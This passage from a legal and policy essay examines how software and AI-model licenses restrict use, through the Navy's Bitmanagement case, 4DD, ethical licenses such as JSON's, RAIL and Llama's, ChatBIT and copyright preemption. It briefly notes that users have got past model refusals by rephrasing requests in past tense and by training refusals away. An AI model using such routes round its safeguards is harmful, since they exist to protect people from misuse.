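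If SFC's theory succeeds, it might encourage people under surveillance to sue over a broken use restriction. They could show that the breach harmed them, while the developer often cannot show harm to itself. But SFC received a copy of the software, and the license gives recipients a specific benefit. Someone whose messages a model has analyzed received nothing from the developer, and would have to show that the developer and the customer intended to give people like them a right to sue. Developers can grant or exclude that right in the contract, but they might hesitate to grant it because it would expose their customers to lawsuits from strangers. Even with that right, people could sue only if they knew about the surveillance.

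### The Navy's 429,567 copies

Bitmanagement, a small German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program that displays maps and buildings in three dimensions. The U.S. Navy used it to view its bases. Between 2006 and 2012, the Navy bought 119 licenses through a reseller, each for one computer.

Bitmanagement normally kept some technical control over its software by requiring each user to contact the company for a key that unlocked the program on a particular computer. The Navy could not approve this for its secure network, so in 2006 Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any machine, and later an installer designed for large numbers of computers.

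In 2011 the Navy asked to install the program widely and use Flexera, a tracking tool it already had, to limit how many people could run it at once. Both sides expected the tracking data to show how many more licenses the Navy needed. From July 2013 the Navy installed the program across its network, but Flexera never controlled the version that ran in web browsers. The Navy bought no more licenses, and Bitmanagement sued in 2016.

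The trial court ruled for the government in 2019, finding that the company's encouraging emails had given the Navy an implied license (one that arises from the parties' conduct) to install the program on all its computers. The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021) reversed the outcome. Judge O'Malley accepted that there was an implied license but held that the Navy had broken a condition of it. She acknowledged that courts presume license terms to be covenants. But she reasoned that the tracking requirement was a condition, because tracking was the only plausible reason for a company to allow mass copying of its product for free. Without tracking from the start, the Navy would have had no basis for buying more licenses. The government argued that Bitmanagement had failed to supply software that worked with Flexera. O'Malley answered that only the Navy could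 check whether the tracking worked, and that it should not have made the copies if the tracking didn't work.

Her ruling suggests that an AI developer could strengthen a surveillance ban by allowing customers to install its model only if they run the developer's classifiers. A customer who turned the classifiers off would then be copying without permission. A court following *MDY* might not accept this, because limiting how many people can use the copies, as Flexera did, is closer to the ordinary concerns of copyright than detecting surveillance is. Even if the condition were enforceable, the license would only help keep the classifiers running, so the developer would still need them as a safeguard.

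After winning on liability, Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court awarded $154,400, about 36 cents a copy, and the Federal Circuit upheld that award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). Wilson (2025), in *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, notes that the case had taken more than eight years.

The court reached this figure by imagining the deal the two sides would have made in 2013, before the infringement began. It concluded that they would have based the price mainly on use. The Navy's records showed few users, so the court priced 597 individual licenses at $200 each and another 100 shared licenses at $350 each. It also found that the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position, because Bitmanagement was struggling financially and the Navy was one of its most important customers.

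The missing tracking data also affected the amount of damages. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, and only for use with one of its own systems. To make up for the missing data, the trial court used the number of users in the busiest recorded year, which was 224. Judge Stark found this reasonable and noted that Bitmanagement had offered no competing estimate. A developer that relies on a customer to monitor itself may face the same difficulty, and a customer would not want to log its use of a model for mass surveillance.

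### Why a court will usually not order the government to stop

People can sue the United States only where Congress has consented, and for copyright infringement it has consented to claims for money. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), the "exclusive action" for infringement by the government is a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for the owner's "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner can instead choose the minimum statutory damages of $750 per work. The statute derives from eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. In his 2025 opinion, Stark quoted an earlier description of infringement by the government as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license".

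That description fits Bitmanagement fairly well, since the company wanted to sell the Navy more licenses, but it is a poor fit for a surveillance ban. A developer that refuses to license its model for surveillance at any price could receive, after years of litigation, a court's estimate of what a willing developer would have charged. The agency could keep using the model for surveillance in the meantime. Terminating the license would not help much, because any use after termination would lead to the same claim for money.

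The developer usually cannot avoid this by suing a contractor, because the statute also covers those who infringe while working for the government with its authorization or consent. The law firm Knobbe Martens (2026) describes how the parallel rule for patents protected AeroVironment, which had helped build NASA's Mars helicopter. The inventors' remedy was to sue the United States for compensation. Blizzard won a DMCA claim against MDY, but a developer cannot bring one against the government. The Federal Circuit held in *Blueport v. United States* (2008) that Congress had not consented to such suits.

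A more recent dispute shows how little a developer may learn about what happens inside a government network. In 2013, 4DD licensed software for combining medical records to the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The software had built-in tools for detecting unauthorized copies, but the government considered the tools a security risk on its networks, so it monitored its own compliance. Its contractor then made thousands of extra copies. After 4DD complained, the two sides agreed that the government had exceeded its license by 168 processor cores (the units in which 4DD charged for the main program), and the government paid about $1.7 million. During the settlement talks, an official ordered the deletion of all the copies at a government test center, and the settlement did not count those copies.

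4DD sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which put the excess at 290,334 cores. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA*, the judge wrote that officials had tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence. He awarded 4DD about $12.7 million of the more than $5 billion it had sought, after separately ordering roughly $1.1 million in sanctions for the lost evidence.

The Federal Circuit vacated even that award in July in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), partly because the trial judge, in imagining the negotiation, had been influenced by knowing that the government later abandoned the software. Judge Hughes also held that the government does not have to pay the higher statutory damages for willful infringement, because the statute allows only compensation. A private company that deliberately ignored a license would face that extra liability. 4DD asked the court to reconsider in a petition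 reported in September by Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026), arguing that the two prices it had actually negotiated established the software's value.

Contract claims against the United States rest instead on the Tucker Act, which lets people sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims. Courts read the act as generally barring orders that would force an agency to perform a contract. Claims that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers follow other rules, and courts can sometimes issue injunctions in those cases.

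Most federal software contracts also fall under the Contract Disputes Act, which requires a contractor to take its claim to the agency's contracting officer before going to court. A claim for money must explain its basis and state a definite amount. Bloomberg Law's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that HealtheState, a medical software company, lost a contract claim over the Army's use of its program because it had given varying calculations and open-ended amounts. A developer objecting to surveillance would have particular trouble stating a definite amount, since it may be unable to put a figure on its loss.

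The act also allows only contractors to sue. Bitmanagement had sold through a reseller and agreed at trial that it had no direct contract with the United States. A developer that supplies its model through a cloud company or a defense contractor could be in the same position and have to rely on that company to bring the claim.

A developer with its own federal contract can ask the contracting officer to interpret a disputed term without having to put a price on the breach, then challenge the answer before a court or an appeals board. The ruling could establish whether a particular program counts as mass surveillance. But the agency answers first, and the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the contractor to keep performing during the dispute. Other procurement clauses can override a vendor's own termination terms.

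## Ethical licenses from JSON to the Responsible AI Licenses

AutoCAD, World of Warcraft and BS Contact Geo were commercial products, and their owners restricted use mainly to protect revenue. Some programmers who give their software away have used its license to restrict use on moral grounds. They are in much the same position as the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone can take a copy, they rarely know who has one, and they lose no payment when someone breaks the terms.

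### "Good, not Evil"

In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, released JSON software under a modified MIT License. The standard license permits almost anything, but Crockford added one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He used the same modified license for other programs, including JSLint, which checks JavaScript code for likely mistakes. Fontana (2017), in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, could not tell whether Crockford meant the sentence as a joke, a political statement or both.

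Corporate lawyers took the clause seriously. Crockford told an audience that about once a year a lawyer at IBM wrote to request a special license, because IBM was fairly sure it wouldn't use his code for evil but couldn't vouch for its customers. According to a transcript posted to Debian's mailing list (2010), he gave "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint for evil. Meeker (2019) recalled in *Good and not Evil* that her own clients had asked her for years what to do about the clause.

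The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many widely used open-source projects, accepted code under the JSON License until 2016. That October, a member of its legal mailing list complained that the license was discouraging people from adopting Apache software. Jagielski (2016), the foundation's head of legal affairs, then banned the license in *JSON License and Apache Projects* and gave projects that already used such code until April 30, 2017, to replace it. He acknowledged that users had raised no real outcry, but he banned the license because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had never approved it. The foundation's *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* gives another reason, that restrictions like "Don't be evil" are subjective and don't specify who judges them.

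The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for the freedom to run, study, change and share software, also rejects the license. In the GNU Project's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them*, the FSF concedes that the clause might be unenforceable but does not assume that it is.

This caution hurt JSHint, a program that volunteers built from JSLint's code. In *JSHint*, Pennisi (2020) describes how Debian and Fedora, two versions of the Linux operating system, left the program out because of the clause. WordPress, which had bundled JSHint with its publishing software, replaced it within weeks of learning about the license. As users left, so did the volunteers who fixed bugs. New features then arrived late, which drove away people who didn't care about licenses, and a rival called ESLint overtook JSHint. Pennisi, who maintained JSHint, acknowledges that the decline had other causes,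 including his own reluctance to make large changes before he had fixed the license.

JSHint took seven years to remove the sentence. Crockford refused to let the project drop it, and JSHint managed without his permission only because the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organization, had privately negotiated a copy of JSLint under the ordinary MIT License. JSHint also had more than 200 contributors, and Pennisi needed consent from those who had made substantial changes to the affected file. One refused, and he could not locate another, who had written much of the code.

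Crockford's clause stayed with the code through a new project and new maintainers, and he never had to sue anyone. But the people who gave up the software did so because they couldn't tell what they would be promising, and nobody in these accounts abandoned a harmful project because of the clause.

### Human rights and the Open Source Definition

The Hippocratic License, created by the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke, replaces good and evil with a more definite standard. It forbids uses that violate human rights and refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Later versions send disputes to arbitration under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration.

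These terms partly answer Apache's complaint by giving an arbitrator a text to apply, but the text is still broad. For example, the declaration prohibits "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and a security agency would argue that its surveillance program is not arbitrary.

The FSF classifies version 1.1 of the Hippocratic License as nonfree because it limits the jobs people can do with the software. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* describes Ehmke as a leading figure in a movement for such licenses, but calls their adoption relatively limited.

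The Open Source Definition rules them out too. Its sixth criterion bars a license from restricting use in any field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. The main aim was to stop licenses from shutting out commercial users. The rule also makes it easier to build on large programs, which may combine code from hundreds of authors. If one author forbade military use and another forbade use by oil companies, anyone who built on the program would have to find and interpret every such restriction, then persuade their customers to accept them all.

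Supporters of the rule can object to some uses but believe that legislatures should forbid harmful conduct, and that software authors lack both the authority and the means to do so. Supporters of ethical licenses reply that legislatures are often slow, or are themselves part of the problem.

### The terms of an OpenRAIL-M license

The RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group founded in 2019, adapted the idea to AI. Its *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a Responsible AI License (RAIL) as one that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same restrictions. An "Open" RAIL also lets people use and redistribute the work for free. An M in a license's name means that the restrictions apply to a model.

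BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, wrote one of the best-known Responsible AI Licenses, Open RAIL-M, after releasing BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The license lets anyone copy, modify and distribute the model, and its copyright permission is perpetual, free and irrevocable. No clause ends this permission when a user breaks a use restriction. To end it, a licensor would have to argue that the permission depends on compliance because it is granted "subject to the terms and conditions of this License".

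Attachment A lists 13 prohibited uses. Some depend on the user's purpose, such as spreading verifiably false information to harm others. Others ban a whole kind of work. Users may not use the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and the license makes no exception for work that a doctor checks. They also may not use it to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as a prediction that someone will commit fraud.

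Attachment A doesn't mention surveillance by name. A police force that profiled suspects with the model would break the law-enforcement clause, but an intelligence agency could argue that its work is not law enforcement. The agency might still break a separate ban on harming people because of their social behavior or predicted personality, but someone would have to prove the harm.

Under paragraphs 4 and 5, anyone who shares the model must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in the next agreement and must require users to comply. This duty covers modified versions, hosted services, and new models trained on the original's output to imitate it.

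A licensor may be better able to enforce the duty to pass on the use restrictions than the restrictions themselves. People may distribute the model "provided that" they meet the license's conditions, the wording that helped Jacobsen against Katzer, and copyright controls distribution. So a company that republished the weights without the restrictions might infringe copyright, if copyright protects weights at all. But a user who obtained the model properly and then profiled asylum seekers with it would probably be liable only for breach of contract.

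Paragraph 7 lets the licensor restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise", update the model electronically, and modify its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A licensor that hosts the model could use these powers as safeguards, but for downloaded weights they are only legal permissions.

RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* explains that BigScience intended the duty to update for critical failures, but that some people feared having to adopt every new version, even a worse one. A variant called OpenRAIL++-M removed the duty. In 2023 the BigCode project wrote a successor license for StarCoder, its code-writing model. The copy in ScanCode LicenseDB keeps the right to restrict use remotely but omits the duty to update.

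### Who has to enforce the restrictions

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell says he thinks the license leaves the most important questions about enforcement open. He points out that a developer must make the restrictions enforceable but has no clear duty to enforce them. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the license whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

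Mitchell also objects to the sentence telling developers to "require" their users "to comply". Under that wording, a developer might need to add a line to its terms, or might have to warn violators or even sue them. He would have users "agree to" comply, because lawyers recognize those words as contract language.

He thinks a stronger license could oblige downstream developers to enforce their terms and report suspected violations to the original developer. It could also give the people harmed a clear right to sue. That would settle, for AI models, whether third parties can enforce a license, which the Software Freedom Conservancy is litigating against Vizio. Of these changes, only the duty to report would help detect violations, and only where a downstream developer had noticed something.

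The RAIL Initiative, which promotes the license, had taken a more relaxed position before Mitchell wrote. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because somebody always could. It also accepts that the restrictions might not be enough against some misuse of openly released models.

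The initiative's FAQ suggests that a licensor first contact the violator, then ask the model's host to take it down, and go to court only as a last resort. Takedown requests suit publicly visible violations, such as a modified model published without the required restrictions. They do little to stop a user who already has the weights and runs them privately.

Kate Downing, another lawyer who works on software licensing, has argued that an AI license cannot be both open and responsible. The two aims conflict in the BigScience license. Because the license is open, the licensor cannot choose the users or take the model back, but it would need those powers to control what users do. The RAIL Initiative agrees in its FAQ that such licenses are not open source, but calls them open in a looser sense because people can reuse, adapt and sell the model for anything outside the restricted uses.

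Someone whose harmless project falls under a restriction can ask the licensor for separate permission. This makes the license more flexible, as Crockford's letter did for IBM, but the person has to find a licensor who will answer. A model that has been modified several times could have as many owners to consult as JSHint did.

The FSF objects to the restrictions altogether. Its April 2026 statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, calls the licenses unethical as well as nonfree. The FSF argues that the licenses do not require developers to release training data or source code, so a developer can advertise its responsibility while its users remain dependent on it. It also argues that use restrictions can keep people from using a program for the common good.

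### How many models carry these licenses

Two studies counted the licenses on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The earlier one, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), analyzed 174,163 model repositories that had a license in January 2024. It also includes interviews with four developers who had chosen responsible AI licenses and a comparison of 77 clauses from seven such licenses.

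RAIL licenses spread quickly, from 209 repositories (1 percent) in September 2022 to 41,700 (24 percent) in January 2024. Only the Apache license was more common. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, however, because many of the most popular models did not use them.

Text-to-image models were the most common kind of model under a restrictive license. The study attributed this to Stable Diffusion, a popular image model released under a RAIL license. Anyone who published a modified Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, so some of the growth may come from developers passing on the terms as required, rather than from thousands of developers each deciding to restrict their models.

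McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, repeated the count on 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAIL licenses made up 12.1 percent and open-source licenses 61.5 percent. If those are shares of the licensed models, the number of models under RAIL licenses had nearly doubled to just under 80,000, while their share had halved. The two studies may have sorted licenses differently, so the size of the fall in share is uncertain.

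Some developers have dropped their restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions and its later R1 model under the MIT License, which has none. Stable Diffusion moved to an open-source license and then back to RAIL. McDuff and colleagues think developers are struggling with uncertainty because no court has tested the clauses.

The 2025 study also examined 308 licenses that people made with an online generator between March 2024 and May 2025. The generator put ten clauses into every license, including bans on weaponry or warfare and on predicting crimes. The clauses also barred users from inferring new personal information about people without their consent, which would cover a good deal of surveillance. Since nobody could remove these clauses, their presence in all 308 licenses is not evidence of what developers wanted.

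The 15 optional clauses are more informative, and about half of the people customized their selection.

| Optional clause | Share of the 308 licenses |
|---|---|
| Intentionally deceiving or misleading others | 25% |
| Defaming or harassing others | 24% |
| Breaking any law | 23% |
| Malware | 19% |
| Building military weapons | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or bodily harm (two similar clauses) | 13% and 14% |

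McDuff and colleagues suggest that people chose the clauses on bodily harm least often because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. People may also have skipped the optional military clauses because the mandatory ban on warfare seemed to cover the same uses.

Neither study measured whether users obey the restrictions. The 2025 paper calls tools for tracking this "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find licensed code inside another product, but they can't easily detect how it is being used. The paper proposes channels for the public to report violations, and fingerprints and watermarks that would link a model or its output to its source. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, so someone would still have to discover the use. Without such tools, according to the paper, developers may try to weaken a model's performance in forbidden areas.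 They would then be relying on behavioral safeguards because the license could not prevent those uses.

### Norms and compliance departments

The best argument for these licenses may be that they can influence behavior without lawsuits. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well against people who read the terms and whom a licensor can find and hold to account. Large companies fit that description because they employ lawyers to review licenses, have assets to lose, and have employees who may report violations.

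The JSON license supports part of this argument, since even a vague sentence from a single programmer changed what IBM, Apache and WordPress did. But IBM asked for an exemption, and Apache and WordPress switched to other code. A company that wants to use a model for surveillance can likewise ask for an exemption or switch to another model. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues listed Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent model families whose licenses had no use restrictions. A restrictive license can therefore keep a careful company away from one model without stopping its project.

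Switching would be harder if every leading developer imposed the same restrictions, so how well the licenses deter misuse depends partly on whether they establish a norm. The 2025 study found that different licenses often share almost identical wording, and the standards body IEEE has published a standard for such clauses. A French government center that advises digital regulators has said it prefers highly open models whose licenses forbid unethical use. These are signs that developers and officials agree on what to prohibit, but the fall in RAIL's share suggests that this agreement has not made the restrictions standard practice.

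To find out whether the norm also influences users, researchers would have to compare what similar organizations do with restricted and unrestricted models, and much of that use is private. The norm probably has the most effect on a company that sells a visible product, has a reputation to protect, and could easily do without the forbidden use, and the least on a security agency that works in secret and considers surveillance part of its mission.

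## Meta's Llama license and restrictions on downloadable models

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models under its own license. People who accept the license can download a model, modify it and share the result. Like the Responsible AI Licenses, Meta's lists prohibited uses. Meta has far more money and lawyers to enforce its terms than a volunteer project does.

### What the Llama license forbids

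Some terms protect Meta's business. A company whose services have more than 700 million users needs separate permission. The July 2023 license for Llama 2 also barred people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 license dropped that ban a year later, but required anyone who built a new model on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

Meta's restrictions on harmful uses are in its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans military uses, warfare and espionage, along with other activities that risk death or injury. The ban makes no exception for particular countries or for defensive work. Another clause bans collecting or inferring sensitive information about people, but only when done "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". A security agency with legal authority to monitor people could argue that this clause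 doesn't apply to it.

Meta kept the military ban for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids users to get around or remove safety measures. This use restriction protects a behavioral safeguard, since someone who trains away the model's refusals breaks the policy even if they do nothing else with the model. But Meta cannot see what people do to a model on their own computers.

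In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was studying open-weight models, Meta cited its policy's ban on "specific high risk use cases" as a protection against misuse. It is often unclear how developers enforce such bans. Klyman reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

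### Chinese military researchers and ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described a model called ChatBIT in an academic paper. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, they further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

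ChatBIT's usefulness is unclear. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the amount of military data "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved with it.

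Meta said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its policy. A spokesperson also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta announced no action against the researchers in these statements, and it had few options. The researchers ran the model themselves, so suspending their access or terminating their license would not have stopped it. A lawsuit would have meant pursuing institutes of a foreign military, probably in a country whose courts had little reason to help. A commentary on ChatBIT from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also observed that Meta's military ban is hard to enforce (RSIS, 2025).

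ChatBIT could be discovered without a monitoring system because its developers had published a paper about it. Reuters found two other projects in the same way. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", which meant processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. The policing project is the closest of the three to surveillance, but Meta's policy covers it least clearly. A military or police unit that kept its work secret would have been much harder to find.

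The terms that applied to ChatBIT are also uncertain. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* identifies the original model as Llama-13B, which suggests first-generation Llama rather than Llama 2. In 2023 Meta asked websites to remove unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and some people contested its requests. Anyone who got the model from one of those sites may never have agreed to Meta's terms.

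### An exception for American agencies

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta made Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to the companies that support them. Startup Daily wrote that the exception reportedly extended to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that it appeared to violate Meta's own policy.

Meta could make the exception because the owner of a license can permit something it otherwise forbids. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others to send the company a detailed request if their intended use is prohibited. The general ban stayed in the policy, so Meta could still decide which militaries had permission.

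The license's ban on military use probably mattered more to American defense contractors than to the PLA. Contractors have to show their customers that they have the right to use the software they supply, so they had a reason to wait for Meta's permission. The PLA's researchers had already built their model without permission.

### Meta's newer models

Meta still offers Llama 3 and Llama 4 to developers, but in 2026 it released newer models under the name Muse. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that in August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer, under the Apache 2.0 license. That license doesn't restrict what people use the model for, so an army can build on Muse Glimmer without Meta's permission.

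In October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and judged that it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model described as proprietary in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Meta therefore keeps the control over access to Muse Wonder that it lacked with ChatBIT.

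### Whether copyright protects a model's weights

Meta could not easily have sued ChatBIT's developers. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer like Meta might lose even against a defendant it could easily sue, including on any copyright claim.

American copyright law requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an AI model to someone who instructs a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the user is not the author. The developer is even less involved in writing that particular poem, and most developers' terms give users whatever rights exist in the output.

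Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the training data and method, but an automated process, not a person, sets the model's billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and a model's weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros in which a computer runs a program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are different, because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and no one writes an earlier, human-readable version of a model's weights.

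A developer could try to claim copyright in its training data instead. But developers collect most of this data from other people's websites, and copyright protects a collection only if someone was creative in selecting or arranging it. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory did not meet this standard, and downloading as much of the internet as possible may not meet it either. Developers also have a tactical reason to avoid this argument. Authors suing them claim that models contain copies of their books, and a developer that called its weights a database of its training data would support that claim.

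Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can usually load the same weights with other software, so this protection gives the developer little control over the model.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, a developer cannot use Jacobsen's successful argument that Katzer had copied his code without meeting the conditions of the license. People don't need permission to copy something that no one owns, so a developer cannot stop them by withdrawing permission.

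Henderson and Lemley's conclusion about weights is a prediction, because it extends the Copyright Office's guidance on output to weights, which the guidance didn't address. A developer could reply that its staff make many creative choices when they write and select examples to shape how a model behaves. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have much control over a model's behavior, but point out that developers don't choose the individual weights.

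### How copyright law can defeat a contract claim

A developer without a copyright would have to rely on its contract, and would first have to show that the user had agreed to one. Courts generally enforce terms that users must click to accept, as they must when downloading Llama from Meta's official site, but generally not terms that are merely posted on a website. People often upload copies of open-weight models elsewhere with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies may not have agreed to any terms.

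Even a user who clicked "accept" may be able to defeat the claim through preemption, the ground on which Judge White dismissed Jacobsen's contract claim. Preemption may apply even if copyright doesn't cover the weights. Congress left some material unprotected so that the public could use it, and a company that could recreate the missing rights in a contract could undo that decision.

Express preemption, one of two kinds, comes from section 301(a) of the Copyright Act, which displaces state-law rights equivalent to those in copyright. Most courts ask whether the state-law claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim for copying. They disagree about whether a promise counts as such an element.

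In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that barred commercial use of a database. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, and many courts have followed that reasoning. Under this approach, copyright law would almost never block a contract claim.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results, drawing visitors away from its site. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction of lyrics, which copyright law already covers.

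Conflict preemption applies when a state-law claim would obstruct the purposes of federal law, even if the claim has an extra element. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, relied on it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, the social media company, had sued a business that collected public posts from X's site and sold the data. Users owned their posts and had given X only a nonexclusive license to display them.

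Alsup found that X's claims interfered with copyright law. They would have let X exclude others from posts it did not own and prevented people from relying on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. They would also have given X control over facts such as user names and numbers of likes, which copyright leaves free for anyone to use.

But he distinguished X's standard terms, which applied to hundreds of millions of users, from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A limit that a developer negotiates with a government department should therefore be safer from preemption than the same limit in Llama's public license.

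### Bans on competition and bans on harmful use

Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to be a much greater problem for terms that protect developers from competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their services to build competing models. A common way to build one is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A developer that sued over distillation would be in almost the same position as Genius, trying to control the copying and reuse of text it didn't own. Its own conduct might also count against it, since developers defend training on other people's work as fair use.

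Bans on harmful use are more likely to survive preemption. Suppose a group pastes ChatGPT's answers into social media as part of a disinformation campaign, and OpenAI sues for breach of contract. The group has copied text, but OpenAI can argue that it is suing over the deception and the damage to its reputation. Henderson and Lemley compare this with a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers to sell T-shirts. The surfers' claims survived preemption because the company had used their identities in advertising, which went beyond republishing the photograph.

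Meta could make a similar argument about ChatBIT. The license allowed people to copy and modify Llama, so Meta would be objecting to the military purpose. The argument works best for a specific term that has little to do with copying. It could still fail if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning, because Llama's license is also a set of standard terms that a company imposes on the public. Alsup said that privacy laws should survive preemption, though, which may help a developer that sues over surveillance.

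Developers have more financial reason to sue a competitor than to sue someone who misuses a model to harm a third party. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for such misuse. They mention people who had used open image models to make fake sexual images of real people, although the models' licenses prohibited it. In 2024, the San Francisco city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites offering such images.

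AI companies may also avoid these lawsuits because winning would make it easier for websites to enforce their own terms against AI companies, which collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it.

### Laws against hacking and circumvention

A developer whose contract and copyright claims fail might turn to two federal laws. The first, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Courts used to apply it to people who had only broken a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had searched a license-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he did not exceed his access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose.

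People who download a model's weights already have access to all of them, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing a filter and generating prohibited images counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone who uses a model to break into another company's computer may violate the act, but because of the break-in rather than the misuse of the model.

The other law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Blizzard used successfully against the maker of a bot that evaded its detection program. That law protects technical controls on copyrighted works. Published weights have no such control to bypass, and a model's refusal is unlikely to qualify as one because users have sometimes got past refusals just by rephrasing a request in the past tense. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that getting around a model's guardrails does not violate the law's ban on circumvention.

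A developer that hosts its model would have a stronger legal claim against a banned user who broke through a login system to get back in.

### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit them, and that developers should rely more on technical measures. They are wary of letting companies make rules for the public through standard terms. Llama's ban on removing safety measures, for example, has no exception for researchers who are testing those measures in good faith. A ban on medical use could do harm if every developer adopted it. Officials who believe that licenses prevent misuse may also see less need for a law.

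One reply, which they accept in part, is that a contract can prohibit conduct that a legislature cannot. The First Amendment protects much hate speech from government bans, but a company may be free to forbid it in a contract. Contracts may also help when the government is the customer, because a legislature that wants its security agencies to have a capability is unlikely to prohibit them from using it. In that case, a developer's refusal to permit the use may be the only limit.

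Another reply is that terms can work without being enforceable. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep a contract even if no court would enforce it. Companies may also obey a doubtful term because a lawsuit is expensive even for the side that wins. Neither effect appears to have restrained ChatBIT's developers.

The case against enforcement is also weaker in some jurisdictions. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a developer might win in the Seventh Circuit, where *ProCD* is the law, against a user who had agreed to its terms. The developer would probably still have to litigate for years to find out.

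### California's mandatory license term

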